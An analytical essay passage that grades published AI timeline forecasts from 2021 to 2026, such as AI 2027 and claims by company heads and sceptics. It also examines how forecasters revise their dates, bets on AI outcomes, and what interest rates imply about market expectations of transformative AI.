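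The early optimists also thought they had such evidence. Minsky's 1967 passage lists machines that played games, did abstract mathematics and handled ordinary language. Some of his colleagues believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, but programs later played great chess without doing so. A 1982 *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser uses the term "first-step fallacy" for treating success with a simple system as the first step to an intelligent one.

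Today's evidence is better than Simon's in at least one respect. He had no measured trend in general ability, while METR's researchers can test theirs against each new model. But Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning money and steady work, from progress by insight. People predict grind fairly well, but insight is harder, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Many old forecasts extrapolated computing power without showing that more of it would be enough to produce AI. Anyone who extends METR's trend to AGI is also forecasting progress by grind, but just over half of the researchers in Cybernews's survey in autumn 2026 thought that AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough.

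## Scoring the confident predictions of 2021 to 2026

Most early predictions of human-level AI were a sentence or two long. Since 2021, several forecasters have published year-by-year scenarios or numbers with deadlines, and enough of those deadlines have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which described how he thought AI would develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives one reader's grades for the first three years:

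| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 16 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Kokotajlo was fully right on 19 of 35 claims, with the share falling from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. This is a good result for such a detailed document. Someone with an 80% chance of being right on each of 35 unrelated claims would have only about one chance in 2,500 of getting them all right. But without a record of what other well-informed people expected in 2021, nobody can tell how many of his correct claims were obvious to everyone in the field.

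Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, judged his predictions more generously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then listed the exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

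*AI 2027* is harder to score because it was not meant as a flat prediction. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario was meant to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began but no longer were at publication. Comparing the pace of events with the scenario's pace therefore makes more sense than checking whether each date was right.

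*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) scores the group's own scenario by giving each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario has the leading company's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario was published in April and $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so by a simple calculation the pace was about a third.

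The scenario was more accurate about revenue than about coding. It put the leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%.

Their overall figure for 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the move from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The figure depends on the averaging method: grouping the predictions by category gives between 58% and 66%, while counting all 15 individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 are about computing power, which the authors consider a less direct sign of progress.

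Authors who grade their own predictions can easily flatter themselves, but these authors chose the less flattering average. They also pointed out that one passage was already true when they published it.

Their lowest score, 17%, was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on a review by Second Thoughts, one author said the score was so low mostly because they had revised their estimate of where uplift started. METR had since found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. Suppose the forecast was a rise from 1.10 to 1.20, and the revised estimates are 1.02 at the start and 1.11 at the end. Uplift would have grown by 0.09, almost the predicted 0.10, but it would be only 0.01 above the original starting point.

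By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Some of the increase may come from faster progress, but the update also dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that contained the SWE-bench miss. The biggest remaining error was about how much the public would care about AI. The scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which the update acknowledges does not seem to have happened.

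Outside checks found broadly similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that AI's skill at operating a computer reached the predicted level about a month late. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, but only 14 of these were confirmed. Its author compares the 51% with the authors' 65%, but the similarity means little because the first figure is a share of predictions and the second measures the speed of progress.

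By November, the scenario looked too slow or far too fast, depending on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI's acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculated that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100. A central version of the model behind the scenario had AI's 80% time horizon reaching about 120 hours, or three work-weeks, by the end of 2026. Todd forecast six hours and thinks his forecast is about right.

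### Company heads

Heads of AI companies mostly make shorter and less precise predictions. The table lists three of the best known and how a strict reader and a generous reader might score them.

| Claim | Deadline | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI will write 90% of the code | September 2025 | Miss | Hit, if one counts lines at companies that use AI most |
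| Sam Altman, OpenAI: AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Miss | Hit, if coding agents are enough |
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Miss | Hit, if excelling at some subjects is enough |

Amodei said in March 2025 that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", but he didn't specify whose code or how to measure this. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, marked this false "in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions* because she doesn't think the number of lines is a relevant measure. One commenter on the piece also thought Amodei was probably wrong, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was quite high.

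The share of code that AI writes can be very different from the share of programmers' work it does. Suppose programmers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI does 90% of that writing without taking any of their time. That removes 36% of their work, so they finish projects about 1.6 times as fast. Even if Amodei's forecast had come true, then, companies would still have needed most of their programmers' time.

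Altman's forecast had two parts. The AI Futures Project found that general-purpose agents, sold as personal assistants, struggled to attract users in 2025. Coding agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, and Kokotajlo and colleagues put the figure at over $2.5 billion the following spring. If high sales of coding agents count as agents joining the workforce, the first part came true. The second part has much less support, since Todd reports that workers used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Altman said only that this might happen, so his defenders can say that no outcome would have proved him wrong.

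In 2025 Musk repeated his prediction in a stronger form, saying that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". This is easier to score than most of his claims because, on the natural reading, a single intellectual task that people still do better would refute it. METR's researchers found that designing AI evaluations was such a task in November 2026, when they judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful. Musk announced after the Riemann proof that superintelligence had arrived, so he might still claim that his prediction was correct by treating an extraordinary result in mathematics as proof of superiority at everything.

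Whether a prediction came true can depend on a success rate that the forecaster didn't state. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's 50% time horizon had reached 12 hours by February, but its 80% horizon was still three or four hours in May. His prediction therefore came true if a 50% success rate is enough, but not if the required rate is 80%.

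Some bold predictions look good even without a generous reading. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely within a year. Todd dates a forecast of this kind by Schmidt to July 2025, so it would have come due in July 2026. OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September, and Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October it released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. In *AI #196*, in late November, Zvi treated the Riemann hypothesis as proved and said that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the main results hold up, Schmidt's forecast was at most a few months early.

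### Confident sceptics

At least one of Gary Marcus's predictions clearly came true. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had used for a bet. The prediction had a number and a deadline, and anyone could check it. Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

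Marcus's clearest miss is about mathematics, where, according to Todd, he called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". A generous reader can defend this claim too, because a world-class mathematician also decides which problems are worth solving and invents new theories, and a human mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof. But that reader should be equally generous to Amodei's forecast about lines of code.

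Many of Marcus's broader claims can't be scored. In March 2026 he wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI had always been "widely off the mark". The projections whose dates had passed were wrong, but most of the dates were still in the future. He also quoted with approval the writer Casey Mock, who thinks people worried about catastrophic AI have been wrong about nearly everything they predicted. Kokotajlo is one of those people, but more than half of his claims about 2022–2024 were fully correct.

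Yann LeCun doesn't have a clear hit or miss in these collections. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, lists as pending both his view that human-level AI is a decade away and Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years. Kokotajlo also said in 2025 that he expected "strong AGI" in five to ten years. The three have very different reputations in this debate, but none of them would be far wrong if AGI arrived ten years after they spoke. They disagree more about whether language models can lead to AGI, which a date alone doesn't test.

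Another sceptic, Taylor Lunt (2025), predicted in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving", and that it would not substantially speed up software projects, a claim Jessica Taylor quotes. The first prediction looks doubtful with a year to go, because METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lunt could answer that the improvement isn't meaningful while people still run the research, and the prediction's wording doesn't settle whether it is.

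Sceptical predictions are better when they name a task and a probability. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. In June, an Anthropic model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, and the author accepts that the prediction seems to have failed. Its Brier score is 0.64. One such miss isn't evidence of bias, but it is useful because the forecaster can't explain it away.

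### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company heads were the main exception. Todd thought that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

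How reassuring this is depends on whether the error grows as forecasts look further ahead. If company heads are always up to a year early, something they expect in two years will take two to three, but if things take up to three times as long as they predict, it will take two to six. Todd's comparison covers too short a period to show which pattern holds, and the difference matters a great deal for predictions of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028.

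He predicted faster progress than most people did, yet his forecasts were still mostly too slow or about right. By his count, about three of the rough projections he published in March 2025 were on track and three or four were too slow. Of five more formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and the other two, on mathematics and programming benchmarks, were much too slow. His revenue forecast may be too high. His median for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached only $100 billion by July.

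He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a benchmark score doubles at a steady rate while it is low, it takes as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects it to gain two points again, starting from 10%, would forecast 12%.

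Even people who study AI acceleration closely were too cautious. Zvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about 2 times for Anthropic. METR's range goes as low as 1.3 times, so Greenblatt's forecast may turn out to have been only slightly too low.

Todd graded himself, as *AI 2027* did, and he had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But most of his comparisons use numbers that other people published before the outcome, so readers can check them. Many of the results also share a cause, which is a bigger limitation. If AI progress since 2024 had returned to its earlier rate, most of the forecasts that now look too slow would have looked about right or too fast. The scorecard therefore provides much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

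### Why another scorecard gives the opposite result

By early September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions, and only one had come true. It was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky because of a bet he made. The four that failed were the three company heads' predictions in the table above and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists. A reader of this site would conclude that AI is overhyped, the opposite of what they would conclude from Todd's post.

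They differ mainly in how they chose the predictions. The ledger collects the "loudest" public claims, and people who make bold claims about the near future usually expect fast progress. Taylor warns about the same selection effect in her own collection, where most of the settled predictions were also too optimistic. Todd uses questions that whole panels answered, so his sample includes people who expected little to happen.

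Both results can come from the same set of opinions. Suppose AI will reach some milestone in 2027 and forecasters' dates average 2030, with a standard deviation of three years. The average forecast is three years too late, but about 5% of forecasters will name 2025 or earlier. If a ledger records only those people's forecasts, every entry will be too early.

The yes-or-no format adds to this. Someone who predicts that AI will do something by 2030 is scored as correct if it happens in 2026, even though they were four years off. A prediction that something *will* happen by a certain date can fail only if that date is too early. To catch forecasts that are too slow, a ledger also has to include predictions that something won't happen, or numerical forecasts. All five settled predictions here were that something would happen.

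The wording of the verdict also matters. The ledger, like the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, marks Hinton wrong because of employment figures. Altman's prediction was also about work, and Amodei's was about how much people would use AI. Only Musk's miss and the Olympiad hit were purely about what AI could do. The Olympiad result is also one of the results that forecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought very unlikely, so it supports both scorecards.

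Five predictions are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, since one success in five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The ledger's ratings of unsettled predictions also change quickly. The number rated on track rose from one to three between its mid-August and early September editions (AI Forecast Ledger).

A longer list doesn't solve the problem if every item counts equally, because a forecaster can be right about many details and wrong about the claim readers most need to know about. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027 and an arms race between the United States and China. *How did Leo do* (2026) used Claude to check his main claims. One reader thought he had done very well for someone writing two years earlier, except perhaps on the race with China, which another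 reader had raised. That race was central to his argument.

### Capability and economic effects

The subject of a prediction explains its accuracy better than who made it. Forecasts of what AI could do were mostly too slow. Forecasts that it would soon change growth or employment on a large scale have not come true so far. In 2025 one online commentator said that the AI agent Manus needed only six more months of improvement to replace half of all white-collar jobs, and Taylor marked this false. Todd had expected most of the economy to carry on as normal, and he reports no large effects on GDP or employment.

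Similarly, an analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

Revenue fits this pattern less well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd says that most panelists also expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. So people have bought and used AI faster than expected, but no large change has appeared in total economic output or employment.

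Simple arithmetic explains part of what puzzles Hanania. If AI lets people work 30% faster on the 5.7% of tasks they use it for, they save about 23% of the time on those tasks, or 1.3% of their total working time. Even if companies turned all of that saved time into extra output, the gain, spread over two or three years, would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in GDP.

Forecasts of transformative AI predict effects on society, and benchmark scores cannot show that these effects have happened. A forecaster who correctly predicted fast progress on benchmarks has therefore not yet been tested on transformation.

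The lack of large economic effects so far doesn't refute most forecasts of transformation. Someone who expects transformation in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2070 would both have predicted a fairly normal economy in 2026, so a normal economy hardly favours either forecast. The lack of effects does count against forecasts that they would have arrived by now. It will count against more forecasts if AI becomes able to do long, well-paid work reliably and growth and employment still don't change much.

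In 2025, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett said he didn't expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, but thought that *AI 2027* would look "~correct based on vibes" until around then. If he is right, capability forecasts could keep succeeding for several more years without settling the argument about whether AI will be transformative.

### Commercial interest

Heads of AI companies benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe that very powerful AI is close. Marcus adds that people who warn about AI have given the companies "essentially free publicity" by convincing governments and the public that the technology is about to change everything. He thinks this has made the companies rich on the strength of a promise they have not kept.

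A stake in a claim is a good reason to ask for outside evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI companies, and they did worse than the companies' leaders over the period Todd examined. The leaders may know more because they see models before anyone else does. If so, they would have an advantage in forecasting the next six to 12 months, when today's unreleased models come out, but much less of one in forecasting the next ten years.

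METR's investigation of Anthropic directly tested the company's claims and supported them. Zvi asks why forecasters had needed METR to tell them what the companies were already saying. One reason is that the companies had an interest in saying it. The test also wasn't fully independent, since Anthropic decided which of METR's findings the public could see. Naam calls Anthropic's redaction of the strongest evidence irresponsible.

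Forecasts can be checked against revenue, which is harder to exaggerate than a prediction. In *AI #190*, Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. That is more than the $38 billion that the *AI 2027* scenario had for the leading company in September. The revenue shows that customers will pay for current AI, but not how much they gain from it. Companies that expect AI to change everything may buy it partly out of fear of being left behind.

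Sceptics and independent forecasters have interests too. Naam asks readers to pay for his newsletter, Marcus has a reputation as a critic to protect, and Todd founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on the risks of AI. Their stakes are far smaller than Amodei's or Altman's, but for all of them, the best protection against bias is to state numbers in advance that others can check.

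### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Forecasters who were right about 2025 and 2026 deserve more trust about 2027, but how much more depends on what the others predicted. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But people can expect HLMI much later without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing everything people do. Epoch AI regards this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose founders include Barnett.

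Suppose a reader starts out with equal confidence in three views:

- **A:** benchmark scores will rise fast, and superintelligence will follow soon.
- **B:** benchmark scores will rise fast, but superintelligence is decades away.
- **C:** benchmark scores will rise slowly, and superintelligence is decades away.

If scores then rise at a rate that is four times as likely under A or B as under C, the reader's confidence in A and in B should each increase from 33% to 44%, and confidence in C should fall to 11%. Further success on benchmarks can eliminate C, but it can never raise confidence in A above 50%, because A and B predict the same scores.

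The successes of *AI 2027* so far have the same weakness. Its events for 2025 and 2026 include better coding agents, rising revenue and more computing power, which many people with long timelines also expected. Its most distinctive claims, that AI will take over AI research and then quickly become superintelligent, are set in 2027.

Evidence on two questions can distinguish A from B earlier: whether AI is already making AI research much faster, and whether its success on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. On the first, METR's estimate for Anthropic favours A, while on the second, the slow growth in reliability that Naam found at OpenAI favours B. Both findings rest on a few months of data from one or two companies, and the better-known predictions in this section hardly mention either question.

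## Revisions, bets and market prices

Until the outcome is known, people can also test forecasters by looking at how they revise their predicted dates after unexpected events, and at whether they bet money on their forecasts or plan their lives around them.

### Dates that recede

A forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year will always have a median the same distance away. At 12.9% a year that distance is five years, because the chance of AGI not arriving within five years is 0.871⁵, or about 50%. This forecaster could expect AGI "in five years" for a decade and look foolish or dishonest, even though their yearly estimate never changed.

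A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives should move their median date back by more than the time that has passed without it. Suppose they think the chance is either 20% or 5%, and consider the two equally likely. Their median is then about six years away. Six years without transformative AI are 2.8 times as likely at the lower rate, so after those years the forecaster should give the lower rate a 74% probability. The median is then another nine years away, which means an honest forecaster has moved the date back nine years in six.

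If all a forecaster learns in a year is that AGI hasn't arrived, their median date cannot move earlier. Only other news, such as a surprising benchmark result, can make it earlier. A median date that moves later is therefore not evidence of bad faith by itself.

A moving date becomes evidence against the forecaster when they were very confident each time. If someone gives AGI a 90% chance within a year, three years running, and is well calibrated, all three forecasts would fail only one time in 1,000. The forecaster with the 12.9% yearly chance would see three years pass without AGI 66% of the time. Musk's dates have stayed about the same distance away. In April 2024 his date was 20 months away, and in August 2026 it was 16 months away, though for a somewhat different target. In between, he said "for sure" about 2026, and if that claim fails, his certainty will count against him far more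 than the moving date.

Keeping the same forecast date isn't obviously better than revising it. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, which may mean that events went as he expected or that he paid little attention to them.

### A test for changes of mind

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to judge revisions without knowing the right forecast. A rational person changes their mind because they have learned something, so on average they should also become more certain. Someone who often changes their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

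The test uses two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. *Uncertainty* is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. For a rational forecaster whose probability goes from $p_0$ to $p_T$, the expected values satisfy

$$E\left[\sum_{t}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

In a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals $(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$. If a rational forecaster expected their next probability to be higher or lower than the current one, they would already have changed the current one. Movement therefore equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

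Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, raises it to 60% after an impressive model, and cuts it to 30% after a disappointing year. The forecast's movement, the sum of its squared changes, is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Its uncertainty, p(1 − p), has risen from 0.16 to 0.21. On average, uncertainty should fall by as much as the forecast moves.

One stream of forecasts proves little, even if it looks as bad as this one. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% can reach 60% up to one time in three, and can fall from there to 30% up to four times in seven, so a stream like this can happen almost one time in five. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a single stream starting at 20% counts as irrational with 95% confidence only if its movement exceeds about 2.2, which would take about seven trips from 20% to 60% and back.

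Too little movement is even harder to detect. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, so each quiet day slightly raises his chances. In an AGI forecast with a deadline, each year without AGI lowers the probability instead. With a constant yearly chance of 12.9%, the probability of AGI within a fixed five-year period starts at 50% and, if AGI doesn't arrive, falls to 43%, 34%, 24%, 13% and finally zero. The movement is only 0.05, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The forecaster is still rational, because the probability would have jumped to 100% in the histories where AGI arrived, but we see only one history.

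The test therefore needs many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% too much on average. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after the researchers removed what looked like trading noise.

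Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters get a lot of weak evidence, since a new model or benchmark score comes out almost every week, so they might revise their forecasts too much. Todd's forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one look more like underreaction to strong evidence.

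The test doesn't work on dates. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.4 is always large, but dates have no fixed range against which to judge a change. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, would be likely under some rational process. Most AI forecasters publish median dates, which have much the same problem.

### Kokotajlo's dates

The AI Futures Project has compiled a history of its forecasters' medians for AGI, which supplies the entries up to 2022 in this table:

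| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance of human–machine parity by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 50% chance of a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His median when he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | His median on joining OpenAI |
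| April 2025 | Later than 2027 | His later statement about *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | Around 2030 | His statement on the revised model |

The first two dates are the group's rough guesses, because a 30% or 40% chance by 2040 doesn't determine a median. The largest documented change came during 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 and Cotra completed her first biological anchors report, either of which could have prompted it. But by November he was also answering a different question, about a point of no return, which could come before AGI.

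Since then, his median has stayed within about three years of 2030. It was about ten years away in November 2020 and only four or five years away in December 2025, which implies that he thought AI was advancing roughly on schedule. If he had believed in a constant yearly chance of AGI, the median would still have been ten years away in December 2025, at 2035. His date has therefore not kept receding, and if AGI doesn't arrive by the early 2030s, it will be easy to see that he was wrong.

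The December 2025 revision got the most attention. The Independent reported that a "doom timeline" had been delayed, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. Kokotajlo explained that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. His own median had moved much less than the headlines suggested, since the scenario's launch post on Astral Codex Ten was already subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again.

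The group moved its forecast later and then earlier within a year, and gave a reason each time. In November the reason was METR's estimate for Anthropic, which contradicted a number the group had published. The reversal could still be an overreaction, but outsiders can at least check whether the estimate justified the November change.

One year's evidence can also push two parts of a forecast in opposite directions, which a single median date would not show. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because atypically fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible beforehand and hadn't happened. It also found a reasonable case for raising the chance of automation by 2033, since the year had made METR's trend more trustworthy, though this didn't outweigh the evidence of slower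 progress.

### Metaculus's dates

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even on questions that require robotics. They treat similar shifts in surveys and models as independent support, but forecasters read one another too much for these shifts to be independent.

A crowd doesn't give reasons for revising its forecast, so researchers have to look at what happened around the time of each revision. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tracked one Metaculus question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic ability and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They compared the median forecast date 15 trading days before and after major model releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. The date moved earlier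 around 17 releases and later around 13.

Forecasters often moved the date later after a new model came out. The split between 17 and 13 is close to what coin flips would produce. This is a good sign, because if new models had reliably brought the date forward, forecasters could have improved their predictions by making that change before each release.

### Bets on AI

A bet forces people to agree on terms and makes careless claims expensive. The bet behind the AI Forecast Ledger's one success was between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky won, but both had thought the result unlikely. At 8% and 16%, the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by only 2 to 1.

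At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten listed tasks, including writing a Pulitzer-quality book, by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. On the money alone, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. But he may have cared more about a public test than about the odds, and the loser's money goes to charity. Because the stakes are small for well-paid people, bets like this are better evidence of what they were willing to say than of how sure they were.

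A bet on transformative AI itself has a worse problem, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone or make everyone rich gains little or nothing from an ordinary bet, however sure they are. Nobody could collect after extinction, and the winnings would hardly matter if everyone were rich.

The usual solution is to pay the believer first. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If this person borrows $10 at no interest, they expect to repay only $5. They should therefore be willing to borrow at any interest rate up to 100%.

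A loan can therefore serve as a bet. Suppose a believer gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and a sceptic gives it 5%. The sceptic lends the believer $100, to be repaid after five years only if transformative AI has not arrived. Ignoring ordinary interest, the believer should accept any repayment up to $200, and the sceptic should accept anything above about $105, so they could agree on any amount in between.

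The sceptic has reason to doubt that the believer will have $200 in five years, because the believer wants the money in order to spend it now. Offering a house as security would solve this, but a believer who owns a house can borrow from a bank at a much lower rate. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists with short timelines similarly borrow now to pay for work on AI safety.

### The interest-rate argument

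If enough investors expected transformative AI soon, they would all want to borrow more or save less, and interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this makes long-term rates a measure of investors' timelines. The argument starts from a standard equation in economics:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, $g$ is economic growth, and $\theta$ is how strongly people prefer to even out their spending over time. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today, so lenders can charge more. Expecting extinction raises $\rho$, which also gives people less reason to save. Expecting either rapid growth or extinction from AI therefore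 raises interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

With $\rho$ at 1%, $\theta$ at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If people see a 20% chance of 30% growth, expected growth is 7.6% and the rate rises to about 8.6%.

That calculation ignores risk, which matters a lot for long loans. A payment in 30 years is worth very little to someone who is extremely rich by then, so people value a 30-year bond mainly for the futures in which growth stays ordinary. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of 30% growth, and that growth will otherwise be 2% a year for the whole period. Taking risk into account, the rate is about 7.7% on a one-year bond but only about 3.8% on a 30-year bond, less than one percentage point higher than without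 AI.

Chow and colleagues allow for risk in their model and let the arrival date vary:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%, below the 2.8% their model gives when the chance of transformative AI is zero. Real rates in their historical data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that market prices were clearly inconsistent with an expectation of transformative AI within ten years.

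The evidence is much weaker against moderate probabilities. The 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. If ordinary events can move the rate that much in a year, nobody could identify the 1.1 points that correspond to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

The last two rows also assume that the yearly chance stays the same if the forecast fails, so someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2027 is almost certain that it will arrive within 30 years. But a forecaster might instead think that it will arrive either by 2027 or not for many decades, because a failure would mean that current methods had reached their limits. The 30-year rate would then rise by only about 2.3 points. A market rate of 1.6% would still count against this forecaster, but far less than the 13-point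 rise suggests.

Other objections are about the theory:

- **New goods.** The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. If growth came mainly as new products, such as cures for ageing, people might save in order to afford them.
- **Unequal gains.** If only a few people become rich, everyone else still has a reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit the whole economy.
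- **Competition for wealth.** Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that each household's share of AI labour will depend on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. In his model, this raises one-year interest rates to 10–16% beforehand, so low rates would be even stronger evidence against short timelines.
- **No reason to correct the price.** Investors who think rates are too low can bet against long-term government bonds, and Christiano has written that he did. If rates rose by three points, a fund holding bonds like these would lose about 60% of its value. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. Someone who doubts that they will may prefer to spend more, and it would take tens of millions of people doing this to move world interest rates.

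Chow and colleagues reply that the last objection holds only if the transition is very sudden and markets are unusually inefficient. This reply works against anyone who expects AI to bring several years of visible change first, but it is weaker against forecasters who expect superintelligence within months of research being automated.

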